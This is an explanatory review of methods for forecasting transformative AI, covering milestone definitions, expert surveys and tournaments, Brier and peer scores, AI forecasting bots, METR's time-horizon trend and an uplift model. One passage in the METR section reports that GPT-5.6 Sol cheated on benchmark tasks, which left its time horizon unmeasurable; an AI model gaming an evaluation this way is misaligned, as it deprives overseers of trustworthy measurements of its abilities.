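# Forecasting and scenario planning for transformative AI: methods, track records and the choice of format

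## What is being forecast, and in what forms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced the term in roughly that sense in 2016, but people had already been trying for decades to predict when human-level machines would arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins its short history of forecasts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated a median date of 2050. Survey teams, prediction platforms, nonprofits and government foresight units now work on the question. Some poll AI researchers, while others extend measured trends, build mathematical models of AI research, stage role-play exercises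 or write scenarios, which are connected accounts of how events could unfold.

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland. It has published two large scenarios. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *AI 2040* (July 2026), the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

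### Milestones

Forecasters often mean different things by artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. This is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter, and it leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead divided human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory, adapted psychometric tests to measure each one in AI models, and scored GPT-4 at 27% of AGI and GPT-5 at 57%.

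Surveys tend to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they have defined it in different ways. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and colleagues, in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, set a much higher standard by using it for unaided machines that outperform humans at every task. The median forecast in that survey was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the date when all occupations would become fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, since full automation of labour requires economic uptake as well as ability. But "automatable" describes what machines could do, whether or not any employer uses them, so the wording alone probably accounts for some of the 69-year gap.

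The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI and works with narrower milestones, three of which recur in the field's recent arguments. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More precisely, the team imagines a present-day company that removes all its human coders and gives the AI 5% of its computing power. The AI qualifies if work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Human engineers could still be worth their salaries after that point.

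A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI system that a company would prefer, for research as a whole, to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. Besides coding ability, it needs what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. In the model, a SAR must also qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best.

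Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's practical test is whether the AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time using half of the country's AI computing power. The team places artificial superintelligence above TED-AI, with a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional.

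Small changes in such definitions can move dates. The headline milestone in the timelines model published with *AI 2027* was a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company would be if every coder matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. AC has a weaker efficiency requirement. A forecast made in 2025 for the superhuman coder and one made in 2026 for AC are therefore about different events, and part of any difference between their dates comes from the definitions rather than a change of mind about AI.

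### Capability, deployment and transformation

AC, SAR and TED-AI all describe what an AI can do, possibly inside the one company that built it. Transformative AI describes what happens to the world. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that lie along this path:

- Capability existence: an AI system with the ability in question exists for the first time, probably within the company that developed it.
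- Operational deployment: firms and public bodies have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working, but society at large does not yet show the effects.
- Onset of societal transformation: the effects become measurable, on a significant scale, in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. Suppose a company trains a system in 2030 that can do most cognitive work. Legal limits and security worries keep it in-house for a while, customers then take years to reorganise around it, and a large effect appears in employment statistics only in 2045. A computer scientist who forecast AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecast no major labour impact until 2045 would both have been right.

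Whether the stages are fifteen years apart is an empirical question. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. So an economist and a computer scientist who agree on every definition can still disagree about how quickly one stage leads to the next. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

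The stage a forecast describes determines when a government needs to act. A model that can help with cyberattacks is dangerous as soon as it exists, perhaps well before anyone would call it AGI, so safety measures have to be timed to capability. Policies on jobs and education can wait for signs in the economy. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

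A forecast also needs to state the conditions it assumes. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its members assumed that the dates did not. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then specified that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments agreed to a long pause next year, an arrival later than forecast would therefore not show that these forecasts were wrong.

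### Dates as probabilities

A careful answer to "when?" is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over the possible dates. Here is an invented one for some milestone:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 14% | 51% |
| Later or never, with less than 14% in any one year | 49% | |

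The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, falls in 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A forecaster with this distribution can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably not arrive that year, since 80% of the probability lies elsewhere.

AI timelines often have this lopsided shape because an unreached milestone cannot arrive before today, but unforeseen obstacles could delay it for decades. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues each gave three dates for AC. Lifland put a 10% chance on it arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His median was about two and a half years after his early date and about forty years before his late one. Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030, only slightly later than Lifland's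 median. Their early dates were similar, and they differed mainly over how late AC could arrive.

These figures changed within three months. After the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's new date for SAR was earlier than his August median for AC, even though a system must qualify as an AC before it can be a SAR.

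The title of *AI 2027* also came from a mode, the year the AI Futures Project considered most likely for AGI at publication. Some readers took 2027 as a firm date, so the project added a note in November 2025 explaining the choice of year and saying that its medians were somewhat later.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability forecast was good. If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been poor, or this may have been the one time in five that such events happen. It takes many forecasts to tell. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

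The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of five events and only one happens, the squared difference is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for that event and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 for each of the other four, so the score is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.16.

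Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who ruled out all five events would have scored 0.20, because the single surprise costs a full point. The forecaster in the example is perfectly calibrated and still has room to improve: a rival who gave 60% to the event that happened and 10% to each of the others would have scored 0.04. A low score takes calibration and also some ability to tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

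Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for transformative AI. It arrives once or not at all, and by the time anyone can score the forecasts, the decisions that depended on them will already have been made. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Graders have to use nearer-term questions instead, such as next year's benchmark scores, and forecasting those well does not guarantee good judgement about an unprecedented event.

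### Five kinds of output

A forecast in the strict sense is a statement of probability precise enough to check later. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Their forecast has a defined milestone and a dated deadline. The range reflects differences within the team, and each member can be scored separately. Such a forecast leaves out the events that would lead to TED-AI and what governments and companies would be doing meanwhile.

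Some scenarios are offered as predictions, describing a course of events and aiming to be right about it. The AI Futures Project wrote of *AI 2027* that "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and said the scenario was not a recommendation. It starts in 2025 and describes the rise of AI agents, China's theft of an American company's model and the automation of AI research, with figures for computing power and revenue. Through the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extrapolates straight-line trends. The team was less certain about 2027, when it thought events could plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster than described. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The team added the slowdown because it also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome, so the two endings should not both be read as best guesses.

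Every detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving one element a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He said an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any specific answer will be unlikely.

Scenario sets describe several contrasting futures, built around the main uncertainties, so that planners can ask how a policy would fare in each. Their writers do not claim that any one of these futures is the right forecast. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The Office left likelihoods out of scope. It could not simply have attached a percentage to each scenario,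 because it did not design the five to be mutually exclusive and expects the real future to mix elements of all of them. It also left out any policy response by the British government, since users are meant to test those responses against the scenarios.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents a similar set of five scenarios but gives each one two endings. The web version, *The future of AI*, sorts the scenarios mainly by whether AI quickly automates AI research and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. The set succeeds if it prepares its users for what happens, even if none of the ten endings comes about.

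*AI 2040* resembles *AI 2027* in format, but the AI Futures Project describes it as "what we think should happen, not what will happen". In the scenario, governments carry out the team's preferred plan, an international deal with full transparency of AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does predict what would follow if they did. The scenario is therefore a long conditional forecast, and nobody will be able to grade most of it if no deal is ever made. Critics can already look for steps where the deal would break down, and the team gives this kind of stress test as a reason for writing a plan as a story.

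In an exercise, participants play governments, companies or AIs and respond to one another as the situation develops, without scripted events. The AI Futures Project's exercise starts in April 2027 of the project's first scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because it is the last point in the story that feels to them anywhere close to a robust prediction. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. Each session produces one sequence of moves by one group. It can reveal a response the organisers had not thought of, but it does not give a probability that real governments would respond the same way.

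## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments

One way to forecast transformative AI is to ask well-informed people when they expect it. The results depend heavily on how the organisers choose respondents, word the questions and combine the replies. Many of the figures in public debate come from three projects. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed a standing group of people since mid-2025. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast, revise it as news comes in and receive a score once the outcome is clear.

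### Who answers

AI Impacts recruits survey respondents from lists of published authors. For its latest survey, in December 2024, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published the year before in one of six leading conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, reports 2,052 replies, or about 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

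Inviting people from a list of authors avoids choosing them for their opinions, but they still decide whether to reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 survey, doubted the results because only 15% had responded. Researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk, and would have answered differently, might have ignored the invitation. The survey team compared participation across groups and found that most had responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance, but the team could only compare traits it knew for everyone on the list, which did not include beliefs about AI.

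The list probably also under-represents staff at leading AI companies, which now publish less in these venues. This may make the survey's forecast dates later. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities and found the academics more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive.

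LEAP recruits experts by profession. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts in the second wave were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. More than half therefore came from economics or policy, and a panel with more engineers could have a different median even if no individual's forecast changed. The institute also surveys roughly 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, and over a thousand members of the public.

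Surveying the same people again has the advantage that a shift in the results cannot come from a change in who answered. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for each survey, and between 2022 and 2023 it went from recruiting through two publication venues to six, so part of any change in its results could come from the different mix of respondents.

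### Wording the question

Since 2022, respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have moved to earlier dates for both of the main milestones they are asked about, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of labour. HLMI requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour requires them to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast for each milestone reaches a 50% probability.

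| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey. It hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 18 years in little more than two. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, 21 months after respondents had answered.

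The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet its date in the latest survey is 56 years later. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so the gap doesn't require anyone to have given inconsistent answers. AI Impacts based its 2116 date for full automation on 774 responses from people who had first considered particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. The survey team is unsure why the gap is so large.

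Even when the definition stays the same, the form of the question affects the answers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents gave the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while others gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years. People who give probabilities tend to imply later dates. Someone with a vague sense that HLMI is twenty years away might name that year for a 50% chance, but say 30% if asked how likely it is within twenty years. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years.

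That is as large as the shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift could still be real, because AI Impacts used both forms in both surveys and pooled the answers, so the framing should have affected both dates similarly. The direction of change in these surveys is therefore better evidence than any one date. Some answers are less sensitive to wording. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts reports that in 2023, three of four differently worded questions about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes gave a median probability of 5%, and the fourth gave 10%.

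LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defined AGI differently, as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The benchmark is human performance in 2025, and the system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

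LEAP's AGI is in most respects easier to achieve than HLMI, which includes physical work, allows no exceptions and has to be cheaper than people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave the earlier date, 2042, even though they were surveyed sixteen months before LEAP's panel. LEAP's system must also be on sale and be recognised by the panel, which could add a few years. But much of the difference probably comes from who answered and how the organisers collected and combined the answers.

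A looser definition can lead some researchers to say that AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years.

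Metaculus needs questions that a moderator can settle without relying on anyone's opinion of what counts as intelligence. Its harder AGI question therefore requires a single system to pass several tests, including two hours of adversarial questioning by human judges and assembling a model car from written instructions. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on Metaculus's AGI questions went from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) gives a somewhat later date for the harder question, around November 2033 as of early 2026. Precise criteria make a question easier to settle but can leave out what people care about. For example, the harder question would stay open if an AI had automated most office work but could not build the car.

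### Turning answers into one date

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst then has to fit a continuous probability curve to each person's three points and combine the curves into one. Both steps involve judgement. AI Impacts has fitted a family of curves called gamma distributions and averaged them. The fitting matters most for distant dates. A respondent who gives a 5% chance within ten years and 20% within twenty has not said when the chance will reach 50%, so that year depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

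The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 30% and 25%. Their average is 50%, so a survey that averages probabilities will report 2040 as its median date. The middle answer is only 30%, so an analyst who takes the median probability for each year will report a later date. AI Impacts' 2042 is the year when the average probability reaches 50%, rather than the date a typical respondent named.

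LEAP's headline date of 2050 needs another adjustment because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never recognises AGI this century. Also assuming recognition before 2100, the median expert put a 25% chance on it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the conditional figures by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which on a straight line between 2050 and 2065 happens in 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the headline date. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

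A single median also doesn't show how far the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to uncertainty within each person's forecast and the rest to disagreement between people.

One response to disagreement is to give more weight to people who have been right before. Reporting superforecasters' answers separately is a crude way to do this, although they earned their records mainly on short-range geopolitical questions. LEAP may eventually allow a more direct approach. Its fourth wave, in late 2025, asked for the best score AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 33% by the end of 2030, a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached shortly after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60%. In *What Experts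 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it intends to identify the most accurate panelists and see what else they believe. If they also expect AGI early, that will be a modest reason to make the panel's date earlier, since a good forecast of a coding score could come from following benchmarks closely.

### Questions that take decades to resolve

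Nobody can score a 2050 forecast for decades, so the institute also collects short-range ones. In LEAP's eighth wave, experts forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the institute will be able to score it in January 2027.

Some long-range questions can also resolve early. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Such a question can resolve early only if the answer is yes, because a no can't be confirmed until the deadline. The first long-range scores will therefore favour people who expected fast progress, whether or not they were well calibrated overall.

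Organisers can also reward participants for something other than predicting the outcome correctly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute, gave its 169 participants an incentive to write persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Organisers can also score participants on how well they predict one another's answers, which doesn't require waiting for the outcome. If the others are well informed and answer honestly, a participant's best guess at their view will often be close to her best guess at the truth. But a participant with good private reasons to disagree will score better if she keeps them to herself.

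LEAP uses panelists' opinions differently, with a later vote of the panel resolving questions that are too vague to settle by measurement, including its question about AGI. The vote avoids decades of argument over whether a system meets the definition, but it means panelists are forecasting the panel's judgment rather than the arrival of AGI itself. For example, a panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but expects her colleagues to deny it until 2040 should answer 2040.

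A similar question about 2030 caused a public dispute. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance of the slow one. A reader commented that the experts had not given these probabilities, and the institute corrected its summary.

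Two panelists can both enter 23% for "rapid" but hold different beliefs. One thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will vote "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. The other is certain that the evidence will be mixed, with 23% voting "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate", and so sees no chance that "rapid" will win the vote. An average of such answers does not show how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

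The critic also objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which would leave panelists who expected less with no suitable option. The institute's own summary, however, described slow progress as AI that is a useful assistant but falls short of transforming society. If some panelists read the scenario the first way and some the second, those who chose "slow" will include people who expect much less progress than others.

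### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now enter forecasting tournaments, usually as "bots", programs that search for news about a question, pass that news to a language model and submit the probability it returns. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus published the instructions they gave their own simple bots. The model first notes how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes. It then describes one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could be yes. After a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, it gives a probability. Their bot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o came fourth among the bots in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth quarter and 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025. Its rank probably fell because its rivals were improving. Metaculus's professional forecasters were still well ahead of the bots at that point.

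The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI and human forecasters with ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about real events. Ben Wilson's review for Metaculus, *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), reports that in October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters did better with 0.081. The typical member of the public had fallen to 22nd on the leaderboard, behind the leading models.

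A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought the comparison with superforecasters was unfair to the models. The superforecasters' score of 0.081 is for their group's median forecast, in which individual errors partly cancel out, while each model forecasts alone. A typical superforecaster working alone would probably score worse and so be closer to the models than the leaderboard suggests.

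Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained of exaggeration in the other direction. In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, superforecasters estimated when AI would beat their own score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI, while the full report was far more qualified. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, and argues that they do best working with AI. As with the 2030 scenarios, the complaint was about the institute's short summary rather than its data.

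The gap between bots and professional forecasters kept narrowing. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that the professionals narrowly beat the bots in a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranks entrants by peer score, which compares the probability each one gave to the actual outcome with the probabilities the others gave. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio, averaged over questions. Someone who gives 60% to an event that then happens, when everyone else gave 50%, earns 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about 18 points. The top ten bots, seven of them built by hobbyists, averaged between 13.2 and 18.9. Their exact order means little, because the uncertainty range around each score was about 8.5 points wide, more than the gap between first and tenth.

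In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems answer the same fifty or so questions each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring 2026 Cup humans came first and second and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus's own bot, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so most regular participants beat it. In the Cup that ended in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place. Luck can strongly affect rankings based on about fifty questions, so one Cup cannot show that the best AI is better than the best person. Together, though, the two Cups are good evidence that the best AI systems and the best people are now about equally good at forecasting events a few months away.

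Neither AI systems nor superforecasters have a comparable record on questions that take decades to resolve, so an AI system's forecast of when AGI will arrive has the same weakness as a superforecaster's. The AI forecast may also not be independent of human ones, because language models are trained on text that includes experts' published forecasts.

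## Extending measured trends

Forecasters can extend a measured trend instead of collecting opinions. They choose a measure that rises as AI improves, fit a curve to its past values, decide what value corresponds to the milestone, and find the date when the curve reaches that value. The AI Futures Project has forecast the Automated Coder (AC) using the length of the tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up human engineers, and the revenue of AI companies.

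### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of task an AI can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

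To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI, and the geometric mean of the successful people's times becomes the task's length. Each AI then attempts every task six times. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. In one form, the curve is

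p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4, which fits a curve with k = 1. On a one-hour task, its chance of success would be 1 / (1 + 1/16), or 94%.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar when the main problem with these systems is reliability. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice between them affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate.

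METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again (METR, 2026). The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024. The choice of tasks affects these figures, as the old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days from 2023.

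Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models' time horizons passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. This doesn't explain the fast growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

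### Measuring the strongest models

METR's estimates have become much less certain as models have improved:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
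| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can't do. As Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the test has few very long tasks, and many of those have guessed rather than measured completion times. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the scale. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. (The first four rows of the table predate it.)

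Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models solve nearly every task in them. METR's test took about a year. In February 2026, METR (2026) called the enlarged test nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, cheating also made it hard to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The 228-task test no longer gives a usable figure for the strongest models.

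METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful.

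### From a horizon to a date

Suppose AC requires an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours in spring 2026, so the horizon must grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028, at 131 days in mid-2029, and at 196 days in early 2031.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A three-year requirement would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using. Nobody has measured what horizon would make a company prefer AI to its engineers, so any requirement is a judgement. By August, the team was unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough.

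The date also depends on whether the doubling time stays the same. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. But the shorter doubling time since 2024 could be an early sign of faster-than-exponential growth. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, nine doublings would take about two years instead of three. Infinitely many would take 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40.

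An AI's time horizon could become infinite if the AI planned, noticed its mistakes and recovered from them as well as a person, because it could then do a task of any length that a person could. Growth might also level off, but METR has seen no sign of slowing, and it can't estimate the ceiling from the rising part of the curve.

### The three-parameter uplift model

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues switched to coding uplift as their favourite measure. This is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they extend the quantity (uplift − 1), which starts at zero when AI is no help, and assume that it grows exponentially. If U is the uplift now, D the doubling time in months and A the uplift at which AI qualifies as AC, then

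months until AC = D × log2((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for present uplift, 20x for uplift at AC and 5 months for the doubling time of (uplift − 1). Going from 1 to 19 takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, putting AC in May 2028. Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028.

The first row below is Kokotajlo's forecast from this simple model, and each of the others changes one input:

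| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

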